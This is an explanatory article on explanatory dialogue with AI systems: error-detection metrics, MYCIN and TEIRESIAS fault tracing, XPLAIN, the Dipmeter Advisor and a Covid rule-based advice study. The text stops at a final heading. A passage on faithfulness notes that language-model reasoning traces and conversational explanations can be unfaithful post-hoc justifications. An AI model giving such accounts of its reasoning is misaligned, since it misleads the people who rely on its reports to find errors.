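# Explanatory dialogue with AI systems: how experts find errors in automated reasoning, and what it does to their trust

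## What an explanatory dialogue is and how error-finding is measured

An explanatory dialogue with an AI system is an exchange in which a person asks questions about a conclusion the system has reached, and each answer can prompt another question. People typically ask why the system reached the conclusion, why it did not reach a different one, and what change in the facts would alter it. Programmers have built systems that answer such questions since the medical expert systems of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, and people now ask language models the same questions. Research on these dialogues is part of explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable to their users. One hope is that a domain expert, someone trained in the subject the system reasons about, might discover through such questioning that the system has made a mistake, and where.

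*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) presents a score for a patient's risk of readmission to hospital in two ways, as a bar chart of contributing factors and as a conversation. Suppose a physician sees a high score for a patient she considers stable. The chart is a static explanation, meaning that it appears once, in fixed form. It shows prior admissions as the largest factor and gives no further detail. In a dialogue, she can ask why the score is high rather than low, learn that the program counted six admissions in the past year, ask which six, and see that four were day visits for a scheduled infusion. The program counted these visits because it treats every visit with a booked bed as an admission.

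Judging that the score is wrong is error detection, and she could do it from her knowledge of the patient alone. Tracing the score to the counting rule is fault localisation. A fault is the defect that produces the wrong output. In this case it is a bad rule, but it can also be a false fact, a missing rule, a bad step in a chain of reasoning, or a pattern that a system learned wrongly from its data. Error detection is enough to protect this patient, but somebody who knows where the fault is can also repair the program before it gives another patient a wrong score.

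### Why researchers turned to dialogue

Early expert systems printed an edited proof trace, the chain of inferences behind a conclusion. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged these traces helpful for debugging a system's stored knowledge but of limited value to most users. One reason, given in Walton's *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (2004), is that a user who lacks the system's knowledge may learn little from a list of its inferences. A better explanation has to start from what the particular user does not understand, and the simplest way to find that out is to let the user ask questions.

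Research on how people explain things to each other supports this. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his main findings is that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. Walton's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", can mean why he ate the apple and not some other food, why Adam ate it and not somebody else, or why he ate it instead of doing something else with it. The physician's "why is this score high?" is ambiguous in the same way. She may want to know why it is high rather than low, or why it is higher than another patient's. The two answers may cite different facts, but a bar chart shows her the same thing in both cases.

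People also rarely give or expect a complete list of causes. They select the one or two that the listener seems not to know. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about a man charged with assault after a school fight, then explained the assault to someone who already knew about either the man or the circumstances. Participants changed the cause they cited to fit what the listener did not know. Extra information can also do harm. When experimenters asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, irrelevant details about him pulled the predictions towards the middle. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared once participants learned that the details had been picked at random, presumably because they no longer took the details as hints.

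A short answer fitted to the question is easier to use than a forty-line trace, but it may leave out the faulty cause, making the error harder to find. Dialogue is meant to address this by keeping each answer brief and letting the user ask follow-up questions to see the rest of the reasoning chain.

It is hard to know when an explanatory dialogue should end. Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, divides the dialogue into opening, explanation and closing stages, and tests whether the listener has understood by shifting to what he calls an examination dialogue. In *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (2011), Bex and Walton present the sequence as a flow chart. The listener asks why, hears an account, finds an anomaly in it, and hears an explanation of the anomaly. The listener then either accepts, which ends the exchange, or probes deeper in an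 examination until the account holds up or fails.

Real conversations are less structured than this. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) analysed 398 explanation dialogues from interviews, court transcripts, chatbot logs and online question sessions. It found no separate examination stage; the closest equivalent was a listener affirming that they had understood. In a follow-up experiment, 14 people played a train-route game with help from a software assistant, whose predictions a hidden person put into words. Of the 101 resulting dialogues, 96 fitted the paper's model, but the experiment did not test whether players noticed bad predictions. If ordinary explanation ends when the listener is satisfied, listeners may stop before they find an error, since Walton warns that the feeling of having understood can be highly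 misleading. A physician who hears "six prior admissions", finds that plausible and stops asking has had a normal conversation but missed the fault.

Disagreement adds a further complication, because someone who asks "why?" may want an explanation or an argument. Under the rules that Bex and Walton propose, a participant may request an explanation only of something that both sides accept. A participant who disputes a claim must challenge it instead, and the other side must then argue for the claim or retract it. The physician accepts that the program produced a high score but disputes that the patient is at high risk, so she may be asking how the program produced the score or why she should believe it. Someone could give her good reasons to believe the score, such as the patient's age and living alone, that had no part in producing it, and she would learn of the counting rule only from an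 account of how the score was produced.

This property is called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. Explanations given in conversation can easily lack it. Mathur and Desai describe a travel assistant that recommends family-friendly parks and, when the user asks why, cites his earlier remarks about travelling with a child. He cannot tell whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to justify it afterwards. The same doubt applies to reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points to evidence that traces need not be faithful to the model's computation, although people often read them as a record of how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation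 hinders localisation because it sends the expert to inspect something that did not cause the error. Follow-up questions may not help if each one produces another plausible but unfaithful reply.

Practitioners still say they want dialogue with models. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers. All 26 already used tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Of the 26, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 25 said that full conversations with the model were important to them. They hoped to treat the model as "another colleague". Also, 24 complained that they had no idea how accurate the explanations were. These are stated preferences from people who had mostly not used a conversational system, and they don't show whether one would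 help anyone find more errors.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites an earlier experiment that provides slightly closer evidence. Domain specialists in that experiment understood incorrect predictions better after several explanations in sequence than after a single one. The experimenters fixed the order, however, so the specialists could not choose what to ask. The result therefore supports giving people more than one explanation, but it doesn't show whether letting them ask questions helps.

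### Trust, reliance and the four possible outcomes

Trust is the user's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows or overrules the system's advice. The two can differ. For example, a physician may report low trust but still approve every score because the ward is busy and checking takes time.

Nor does a rise in either one show that an explanation has helped. Palod and colleagues review earlier work in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. In another study from their review, people who saw explanations one at a time rated unfaithful ones as no less trustworthy than genuine ones. The useful measurement is whether people accept the outputs that are right and reject the outputs that are wrong, which gives four possible outcomes:

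| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Output is right** | *a*: correct acceptance | *b*: false alarm |
| **Output is wrong** | *c*: missed error | *d*: caught error |

If each letter stands for the number of cases in its cell, the measures are as follows.

- Catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that users reject: *d* / (*c* + *d*).
- False alarm rate is the share of right outputs that users reject: *b* / (*a* + *b*).
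- Over-reliance is following wrong advice, cell *c*. As a rate it is *c* / (*c* + *d*), which is one minus the catch rate. Under-reliance, rejecting right advice, is cell *b*, and its rate is the false alarm rate.
- False trust, in the definition that Palod and colleagues use, is the share of accepted outputs that are in fact wrong: *c* / (*a* + *c*).
- Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct: (*a* + *d*) divided by the total.

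Now suppose a system produces 100 outputs and 20 are wrong. Here is how five imaginary users would score.

| User | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 20% | 100% | 100% | nothing accepted |
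| Flips a coin (on average) | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Selective | 12 | 8 | 84% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Suspicious | 12 | 24 | 68% | 60% | 30% | 12.5% |

The user who accepts everything scores 80% accuracy and catches none of the 20 errors. The selective user catches 12 of them, but her accuracy is only four points higher. The suspicious user catches the same 12, but his accuracy is lower than that of the user who accepts everything, because he also rejects 24 sound outputs. Accuracy weighs missed errors and false alarms equally, even when one does more harm than the other. If a false alarm means a second look at a chart and a missed error means an untreated infection, a hospital might well prefer the suspicious user to the one who accepts everything.

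The catch rate can also mislead on its own, because a person who rejects every output scores 100%. It has to be read together with the false alarm rate. If an explanation raises both rates by the same amount, it has made people warier but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

False trust can be low even when a user judges badly. Palod and colleagues note that it is lowest for a user who judges every answer to be wrong. It also changes with the share of outputs that are wrong, even when the user's skill stays the same. If the selective user sees 100 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and still has a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, she accepts 20 wrong outputs and 45 right ones. Her false trust is then 20/65, or about 31%, up from the earlier 10%. With only 2 wrong outputs in 100, it would be about 1%. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their experiment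 wrong because false trust is rare with a nearly perfect system, however carelessly people judge. False-trust figures from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the systems were wrong about equally often.

These numbers measure only error detection. A physician who rejects the readmission score on a hunch, or for a mistaken reason, is counted the same way as one who found the counting rule. To measure localisation, experimenters need to know what the fault is, so they usually insert one themselves, such as a false fact or an altered rule. They then ask participants to point to this seeded fault and count how many do.

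Three questions therefore matter in any trial of explanatory dialogue: whether users found the fault or only rejected the output, whether their trust was deserved, so that they relied on the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, and whether they were domain experts. The third question is partly a dispute about method. Palod and colleagues recruited people who could not solve the test problems, reasoning that anyone who can check an answer independently does not need the explanation and may ignore it. This is a sensible way to isolate the persuasive effect of an explanation, but it suits localisation less well. The physician could tell unaided that the score was wrong, but she needed the explanation to find out that the program was counting day visits. Someone who did not know what an infusion visit was could have read the same list of six admissions and noticed nothing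 odd.

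## MYCIN and TEIRESIAS: physicians tracing a wrong conclusion to a rule

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It stored most of its medical knowledge as rules that it could translate into English, which let physicians look for bad ones. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, used those rules to help a physician trace a wrong conclusion to its source and correct it.

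MYCIN and TEIRESIAS, like the other programs in this section, are historical systems. People wrote their rules by hand, whereas a present-day language model contains no numbered rules to print. This makes it unusually easy to locate faults in MYCIN, because a fault in its medical knowledge was either in the rules, which a physician could read, or an omission from them.

### Rules, WHY and HOW

A MYCIN rule has a premise and a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives the example that if an organism is Gram-negative (a staining result) and round, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise definitely holds. Evidence from several sources accumulates. In one consultation, a physician's answer gave E. coli a certainty of 0.3, and three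 rules then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that draw conclusions about identity. If a rule depended on an unknown fact, such as the organism's category (its broad family), finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN looked for rules about it. When it had no rule for a fact, it asked the physician. It kept a record of every goal and rule it tried, including why any rule had failed.

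The physician could move through this record with two commands, WHY and HOW. Scott and colleagues print an exchange in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN displays Rule 37. MYCIN has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level to a rule that uses the organism's family to identify it.

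The HOW command moves down MYCIN's chain of reasoning. When the physician asks how MYCIN knows that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 27, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8. When she asks how it knows the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question she answered. A physician who had mistyped the stain could find her error this way.

She could also type questions in ordinary English, such as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The program matched her words against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of some 1,400 words. To explain why it had not reached a conclusion, it looked up what had stopped the rules that would have led to that conclusion. This was an early, informal way of handling the why-not questions that later systems handled with formal protocols.

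These answers came from the record of the consultation, so they accurately reported which rules MYCIN had used. But MYCIN could not read the code that chose and applied the rules. Programmers wrote a description of that code into the explanation routines, and a mistake in the description would have produced an answer that did not match what the program did.

### A session with TEIRESIAS

Using WHY and HOW, physicians had to decide for themselves where to look, but TEIRESIAS could direct the search. Davis described the program in his 1976 thesis. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session with it from December 1975.

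MYCIN has just concluded that a patient has a bloodstream infection, probably from E. coli or Pseudomonas aeruginosa. The physician disagrees. Pseudomonas should not be on the list, and two other organisms, Klebsiella pneumoniae and a type of Proteus, should be. TEIRESIAS offers to let him track down the problem himself, to guide him, or to leave it for another day. He chooses guidance, and the program starts with the organism that should not have appeared. It displays the rule responsible, which in paraphrase reads:

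> Rule 184: If the organism's category is unknown, and it is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, then there is weak evidence (0.3) for Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

In answer to prompts from TEIRESIAS, the physician says that the rule is correct but should have failed for this patient, because its first condition was false. MYCIN should have concluded that the category was Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS searches the record for rules that could have supplied this category, finds two, and prints them with the condition that failed in each. In Rule 50, for example, the failed condition is that the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician judges both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied. A rule must therefore be missing, and TEIRESIAS prompts him to enter it.

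At each step the physician either approves the reasoning he is shown or points out what is wrong with it, and none of the questions is about programming. After eight short answers, he knows what the missing rule has to conclude. Davis contrasts this with asking an expert, without context, what knowledge about a patient the program should have. Experts find it easier to identify knowledge the program lacks when they can see a specific mistake and the facts and rules that led to it.

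The physician types a rule in English: if the infection is in the bloodstream and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS interprets English mainly by keywords, and it turns his two conditions into four, including one he didn't write, about catching the infection in hospital. It prints its version for his approval, and he corrects it.

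TEIRESIAS then compares the new rule, Rule 383, with existing rules on the same topic. Rules about an organism's category that mention the culture site and the type of infection usually also mention where the organism entered the body. TEIRESIAS proposes adding such a condition, and the physician agrees. It fills in the gastrointestinal tract, which he had earlier given as the entry point for this patient. It also points out that rules about category usually also include a conclusion about identity, but he declines to add one.

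Finally, TEIRESIAS reruns MYCIN on the same patient. The new diagnosis drops Pseudomonas and includes the two missing organisms. Because MYCIN now has the category, Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule that had failed for lack of a category succeeds. The explanation continued until the program produced the answer the physician expected, whereas ordinary explanations tend to stop when the listener feels satisfied.

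### How far the demonstration goes

The session shows that the method can work, but Davis set it up to succeed. He created the fault by deleting a working rule, chosen because repairing the damage would demonstrate many of the program's features. TEIRESIAS addresses its user as "Dr. Davis" and records him as the author of Rule 383, so the physician was apparently Davis himself, who knew what was missing. In *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a book chapter on TEIRESIAS that uses the same example, the expert has already found the problem himself with the explanation commands. Davis's article gives no figures for how often or how quickly experts find faults by either method.

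The comparison with similar rules is also limited, because it tests whether a new rule is typical, and a typical rule can still be wrong. TEIRESIAS based its expectations about category on only six rules. Davis acknowledges that it could mistake an accidental pattern for a real one, and that if the existing rules are bad it may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path". TEIRESIAS chose the condition about the gastrointestinal tract because it made the rule fit this patient, and Davis concedes that the right condition may be more general. Rerunning one case cannot show whether the rule is too narrow or gives wrong answers for other patients.

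The method also assumes that the program works except for one or a few missing or incorrect rules. Davis thought this was realistic late in building a system, but not early on, when whole areas of knowledge are missing.

The infectious disease specialists on the project never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS, according to *Knowledge Engineering*, the MYCIN group's account of how it built the system. The group still considered the experiment highly successful and reused much of the code. The group normally corrected rules by a slower method. A specialist told a programmer what to change, the programmer made the change and reran old cases, and the two discussed anything that had gone wrong. The specialist then tried new cases until another problem turned up.

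This work also undermined two of the group's assumptions. The group had expected that specialists could write rules without looking at the others, but some wanted to compare a new rule with similar ones, mostly because they found certainty factors hard to assign. The group had also expected that specialists would not need to learn how the program applied its rules. Sometimes they did, because their medical knowledge let them judge whether a rule was true but not always predict what it would do in the program.

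### Good advice, untested explanations

The best-known test of MYCIN did not include its explanations. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the system's treatment choices with those of nine human prescribers on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. The human prescriptions came from five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident, a medical student, and the doctors who had treated each patient.

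Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the specialist's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
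| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). With only ten cases, it is safer to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists than that it was better.

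The evaluators judged the quality of MYCIN's advice from case summaries and prescriptions. They never saw a rule or typed WHY, so the study did not test whether MYCIN's explanations helped anyone notice bad advice. Yu and colleagues list MYCIN's ability to justify its recommendations among its other features, and they leave open whether practising physicians would accept the system.

Measuring how many of MYCIN's errors physicians caught would also have required agreement on which outputs were wrong, and in one case the experts split evenly. MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone for meningococcal meningitis. Four evaluators had made the same choice, but the other four had added a second drug and rated MYCIN's treatment unacceptable. Planting known errors avoids this problem, and more recent experiments have given clinicians deliberately faulty advice.

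Researchers in this period justified explanation mainly as a way to gain acceptance, and Scott and colleagues argued that experts were more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. In *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) used a questionnaire to ask physicians what they expected and demanded of such programs. A substantial share thought that computer consultation would eventually benefit medical practice, and physicians' top demand was that programs be able to explain their diagnoses and treatments. Like the later interviews in which doctors asked for conversations with models, the survey recorded only what physicians wanted.

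### The reasons missing from the rules

When TEIRESIAS prompts a physician to say whether Rule 184 is correct, the physician has to supply the reasons for or against it, because the rule contains none. William Clancey encountered this problem soon after joining the MYCIN project in January 1975. That April he wrote an essay asking why one simple rule was so hard to understand, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993). The rule excludes the antibiotic tetracycline for young children because the drug can permanently discolour teeth that are still forming, but the rule doesn't include that reason. Someone who didn't know it could type WHY repeatedly without learning it, and would have no basis for judging whether the age limit was right.

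Clancey developed the point in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). A rule linking a finding to a diagnosis condenses an underlying model of disease, and only that model can justify the rule. MYCIN's rules omitted this model, which he called support knowledge. MYCIN also left implicit its strategic knowledge (how to approach a case) and its structural knowledge (how facts and hypotheses are organised). He argued that making all three explicit would make a system easier to understand and modify.

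*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* traces the limit to the WHY command. MYCIN treated every WHY as asking which rule needed a given fact and what that rule concluded. Davis had pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN could not answer "why" in its other senses, and had named the missing justifications as one cause.

His own session has the same gap. Specialists on the project had occasionally been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make no sense, so TEIRESIAS required anyone adding a rule to record a reason for it. The reason recorded for Rule 383 is that the program had failed to work out the category, which let Rule 184 reach a wrong identity. That explains why somebody wanted the rule, but not why a bloodstream infection that entered through the gut should point to Enterobacteriaceae, which a later physician would need to know if she doubted the rule.

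Traces are still useful for finding faults, despite Clancey's objection. The physician in Davis's session identified the missing rule without seeing any justifications, because he could judge the existing rules from his own knowledge. The objection matters more for students and for experts looking at a rule outside their specialty. They may approve a bad rule because it looks like the others, or reject a good one because they don't understand its purpose.

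Swartout built XPLAIN for the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis. Earlier programs explained themselves with text that a programmer had prepared, or by translating their own code into English, so they could not give a reason that nobody had put into them. XPLAIN generated the advisory program from stated medical facts and principles and recorded how it did so, which let it cite those principles when a user asked for a reason.

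### Narrowing the suspects before asking the expert

XPLAIN stored reasons to show them to users. In *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985) stored them so that a program could work out which belief behind a rule was likely to be wrong, saving the specialist most of the search. They tried this on the Dipmeter Advisor, a program that inferred underground structures from the tilt of rock layers along a borehole.

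One of its rules identifies a late fault, a break that formed after the surrounding rock had compacted. Such a fault usually has a thin zone of distorted layers just above it. The rule requires this zone to take up less than 50 feet of the borehole, a limit that follows from geometry. On the Gulf Coast, the zone is typically less than 13 feet thick and its angle is less than 75 degrees. The length of borehole that passes through it is

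length = thickness / cos(angle),

and 13 / cos 75° is about 50 feet.

In the worked example, a geologist tells the program that a fault it labelled only as "normal" is a late fault. The program finds that its late-fault rule could have reached this conclusion but did not apply. The geologist agrees with the rest of the program's reading of the data. The distorted zone is in the right place but is longer than the rule's limit of 50 feet. That limit is therefore too strict, and the program has to work out why.

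The rule rests on some 65 supporting beliefs. The program rules out those that are true by definition and leaves any that belong to general geological theory until it has tried everything else. It also rules out beliefs that could not have caused an error in the observed direction. For example, one belief is that the wall of the borehole has not caved in, but a cave-in would make the distorted zone look shorter, so it cannot explain a zone that looks too long. Two possibilities remain. The 13-foot limit on the thickness may be too low, or the 75-degree limit on the angle may be too low. At 80 degrees, for instance, a zone 13 feet thick would take up about 75 feet of borehole.

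The program would then look for other data on the thickness and angle of this fault. Even if it found the rule responsible for the error, it might be right to leave that rule alone. Many of the Dipmeter Advisor's rules were deliberate simplifications, which Smith and colleagues call "convenient falsehoods", and a single fault at an unusual angle is a poor reason to change one. TEIRESIAS could not distinguish a mistaken rule from a simplification that failed in an unusual case, because its rules included no record of the assumptions behind them.

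Smith and colleagues report no trial with geologists, so how much time the method would save a specialist is unknown. Unlike TEIRESIAS, the method also needs somebody to supply the supporting beliefs. The researchers wrote out all 65 by hand for this one rule, and they worried that asking specialists to do the same for every rule would be a serious burden. They had built a prototype that generated rules and their justifications together from an approximate theory, but they did not yet know how well this would work in a field like geology, where the theory is imperfect. If the error was in the theory, the program could only go back and question the specialist.

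## A Covid advice system: finding a disagreement by asking why and why not

TEIRESIAS was designed on the assumption that the physician was right and the program wrong. But a user who disagrees with a program may be the one missing a fact or a rule. In *Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems* (2022), Xu, Collenette and colleagues proposed a dialogue that works without assuming which side is right. They tried it on the Covid Advice System, a small program that applied hand-written rules about pandemic restrictions. *Dialogue Explanations for Rule-Based AI Systems* (2023), by the same four researchers, gives the full protocol, with proofs and a breakdown of the user study.

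### Facts, rules and proof trees

The user and the system each start with some facts and some rules. The rules resemble MYCIN's but have no certainty factors, so a conclusion either follows or it doesn't. The main example needs only two rules:

> R1: If someone is vaccinated and does not have symptoms, they can meet friends.
>
> R2: If someone does not have a sense of taste and smell, they have symptoms.

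The system treats a statement as false whenever it cannot prove it, a convention called negation as failure. If nobody has told it that Jack has a sense of taste and smell, it therefore applies R2 and concludes from the missing information that he has symptoms.

A proof tree shows how one side reached a conclusion. The root is the conclusion, labelled with the rule that produced it, and the rule's conditions branch off from the root. Each condition is a starting fact (labelled "initial"), the result of another rule, or something that this side could not prove (labelled "unprovable"). The tree for "Jack can meet friends" has three nodes: the conclusion (by R1), "Jack is vaccinated" (initial) and "Jack has symptoms" (unprovable). When a side cannot prove the conclusion, its tree is a single node labelled "unprovable", so the user learns nothing from it.

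### Seven statements and a record of the other side

The two sides take turns, each making one of seven statements. In this protocol, believing something means only having it as a fact or being able to prove it.

- *Why*: a request for the other side's reason for believing a statement.
- *Why not*: a request for the other side's reason for not believing a statement.
- *Initial fact*: the reply that the statement was one of the speaker's starting facts.
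- *Rule*: the reply that the speaker deduced the statement, with the rule and its conditions.
- *Different fact*: the announcement that one side started with a particular fact and the other did not. This ends the dialogue.
- *Different rule*: the same announcement about a rule, which also ends the dialogue.
- *Pass*: a skipped turn, which the protocol allows only when the speaker has no other legal move.

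The reply to a "why" covers one step of the proof. If the listener wants the step below it, they have to ask again.

A "why not" is harder to answer because there is no proof to show, and several rules might each have produced the conclusion if the facts had been different. Under the protocol, the side that received the "why not" doesn't list every reason the conclusion failed. It asks why the other side believes the statement, then looks through that proof for a step it does not accept.

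Each side also keeps four lists about the other: what it believes, what it does not believe, which facts it started with, and which rules it has used. Each side adds to its lists only from what the other says. If the user cites R1 as the reason Jack can meet friends, the system records that the user believes Jack is vaccinated and does not believe he has symptoms. Questions add to the lists too, since someone who asks why a statement is true presumably doesn't believe it. A side may ask only about statements on its lists where its own view differs, so the dialogue skips everything the two sides agree on. Neither side may repeat a question.

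### Can Jack meet his friends?

Suppose the user knows that Jack has a sense of taste and smell, but the system does not have this fact. Both have R1, R2 and the fact that he is vaccinated. The system concludes that Jack has symptoms and cannot meet his friends, while the user concludes that he can meet them.

The user starts by asking why Jack can't meet his friends. The system has no proof to show, so it asks why the user thinks he can. The user cites R1, under which Jack can meet friends because he is vaccinated and has no symptoms. The system compares these two conditions with its own conclusions. It agrees about the vaccination, so that doesn't come up again, but it disagrees about the symptoms and asks why the user does not believe that Jack has any.

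Now the user has no proof to show, and asks in return why the system believes that Jack has symptoms. The system cites R2 and its condition, that Jack does not have a sense of taste and smell. The user started with the opposite fact, and can end the dialogue by stating the difference.

That takes seven statements. It could also have taken ten, if the user had asked why the system does not believe that Jack can taste and smell, waited for the system to reverse the question, and replied that this was an initial fact. The system would then have reported the same difference.

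### What the proofs guarantee

Xu and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends, because the proof trees contain finitely many statements and neither side may repeat a question. They also prove that the last statement names a fact or rule that one side has and the other lacks.

The dialogue always finds a difference when one side can prove a statement and the other cannot. If the first side had the statement as a starting fact, the other side lacks that fact. If the first side deduced it with a rule, either the other side lacks the rule, or both sides have it and disagree about at least one of its conditions, since otherwise they would have reached the same conclusion. The same reasoning then applies to that condition, one level further down the tree. Because the trees are finite, this must end at a fact or a rule that only one side has.

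The argument depends on both sides reasoning correctly. A user who overlooks a step may disagree with the system even when both have the same facts and rules. The deductions must also be complete, which means that a side that failed to prove something has checked every condition of every rule that could have proved it. The Covid Advice System made these extra checks during the dialogue, when a question required them.

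Finally, the two sides must be able to match their rules. The proofs assume that every rule has a label and that rules with the same label are identical. Two programs can easily be set up this way, but a physician's knowledge has no labels. If she gives a reason in her own words, somebody has to decide whether it is the same as the program's rule or slightly different, and the whole disagreement may depend on that decision.

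Even when all the assumptions hold, the dialogue shows where the user and the system differ but not which of them is wrong. Suppose Jack lost his sense of taste yesterday and the user has not heard. The conversation would run as before and end on the same statement, but the system's advice would be right and the user's fact would be out of date. The dialogue shows what to ask Jack, which is a large part of fault localisation, but somebody still has to ask him, because the last step needs evidence from outside the conversation.

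The dialogue may also find only one of several differences. If the system lacked Jack's vaccination record as well, telling it about his sense of taste would not change its advice. Xu and colleagues left for later work a way for users to test whether removing a difference would change the conclusion. If the user and the system share a false rule, they will agree on a wrong answer and have no reason to start a dialogue.

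### The study with 24 volunteers

The researchers built the Covid Advice System in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and participants used it through a text terminal. At each turn, the system offered a menu of legal replies, so participants didn't have to learn the protocol. In one example, Harry and Sara want to meet, and the system advises against it because it has no record that Harry is vaccinated. The user asks why not, the system asks why the user thinks they can meet, and the user picks a rule from a list. The system cannot prove one of the rule's conditions, that Harry is vaccinated, so it asks about that. When the user replies that it is an initial fact, the system reports that it has found a difference.

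In another example, the system advises Sarah to isolate because she has been in contact with an infected person and has not taken a test. The user knows that she has a negative PCR result and has a rule that anyone with such a result has taken a test. The system lacks this rule, which would be obvious to a person.

The 24 volunteers were staff and students of the computer science department at the University of Manchester. The researchers wrote six scenarios. In each, the user's facts or rules differed from the system's in one respect, and the system reached a conclusion the user should not have been able to derive. Each participant did two scenarios, one with the system's proof tree and one with the dialogue, so four people saw each combination of scenario and explanation. Afterwards, participants wrote down what they thought the difference was and rated each explanation from 0 to 4 for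 ease and helpfulness.

| Scenario | Cause of the disagreement | Nodes in the tree | Found it with the tree (of 4) | Found it by dialogue (of 4) | Ease: tree / dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | System lacks a fact | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 / 2.5 |
| 2 | User lacks a fact | 14 | 4 | 4 | 2.25 / 2.5 |
| 3 | User lacks a rule | 18 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 / 3 |
| 4 | System lacks a rule | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 / 2.75 |
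| 5 | System lacks a fact | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 / 2.75 |
| 6 | Rules differ | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 / 3 |
| All | | | 15 of 24 | 21 of 24 | |

Of the 24 participants, 20 preferred the dialogue to the tree and 18 found it easy. They gave 21 correct answers with the dialogue and 15 with the tree, but the whole difference in score comes from scenarios 1 and 4, where the "tree" was a single node labelled "unprovable" and nobody could have found the disagreement from it. In the other four scenarios, 15 of 16 people found it with the tree and 14 of 16 by dialogue. Participants rated the dialogue somewhat easier in those four (2.8 against 2.3 on average) but no more helpful (2.2 against 2.25).

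So when the tree contained the relevant information, these participants found the difference about as well by reading the tree as by asking questions. The samples are much too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either method. The program also helped the dialogue users by telling them when it had found a difference, while people with the tree had to compare the tree with their own facts and rules. The researchers marked leniently, accepting correct but minimal answers, such as that there was a different rule, without requiring participants to identify the rule.

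The result for scenarios 1 and 4 is still useful, because users often want to know why a system did *not* conclude something. But dialogue is not the only way to tell them. MYCIN could answer such questions by looking up what had stopped the relevant rules, and a static page could list each rule that might have allowed the meeting, along with the condition that failed. Nobody in the study saw such a page, so it is unclear whether people benefited from asking questions or just from getting an informative answer.

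The study also could not measure error detection. Every scenario contained a disagreement, and participants did not have to judge which side was right, so the study yields no catch rate or false alarm rate. Participants worked from facts and rules the researchers gave them, which Xu and colleagues thought had demanded a lot of mental effort. A domain expert could use her own knowledge instead of repeatedly checking a sheet, but she would have to match that knowledge to the system's rules. Xu (2023), in *Explanation through Dialogue for Reasoning Systems*, planned to extend the work to rules extracted from neural networks and to users who agree with the system but want to know more.

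### How many questions a search needs

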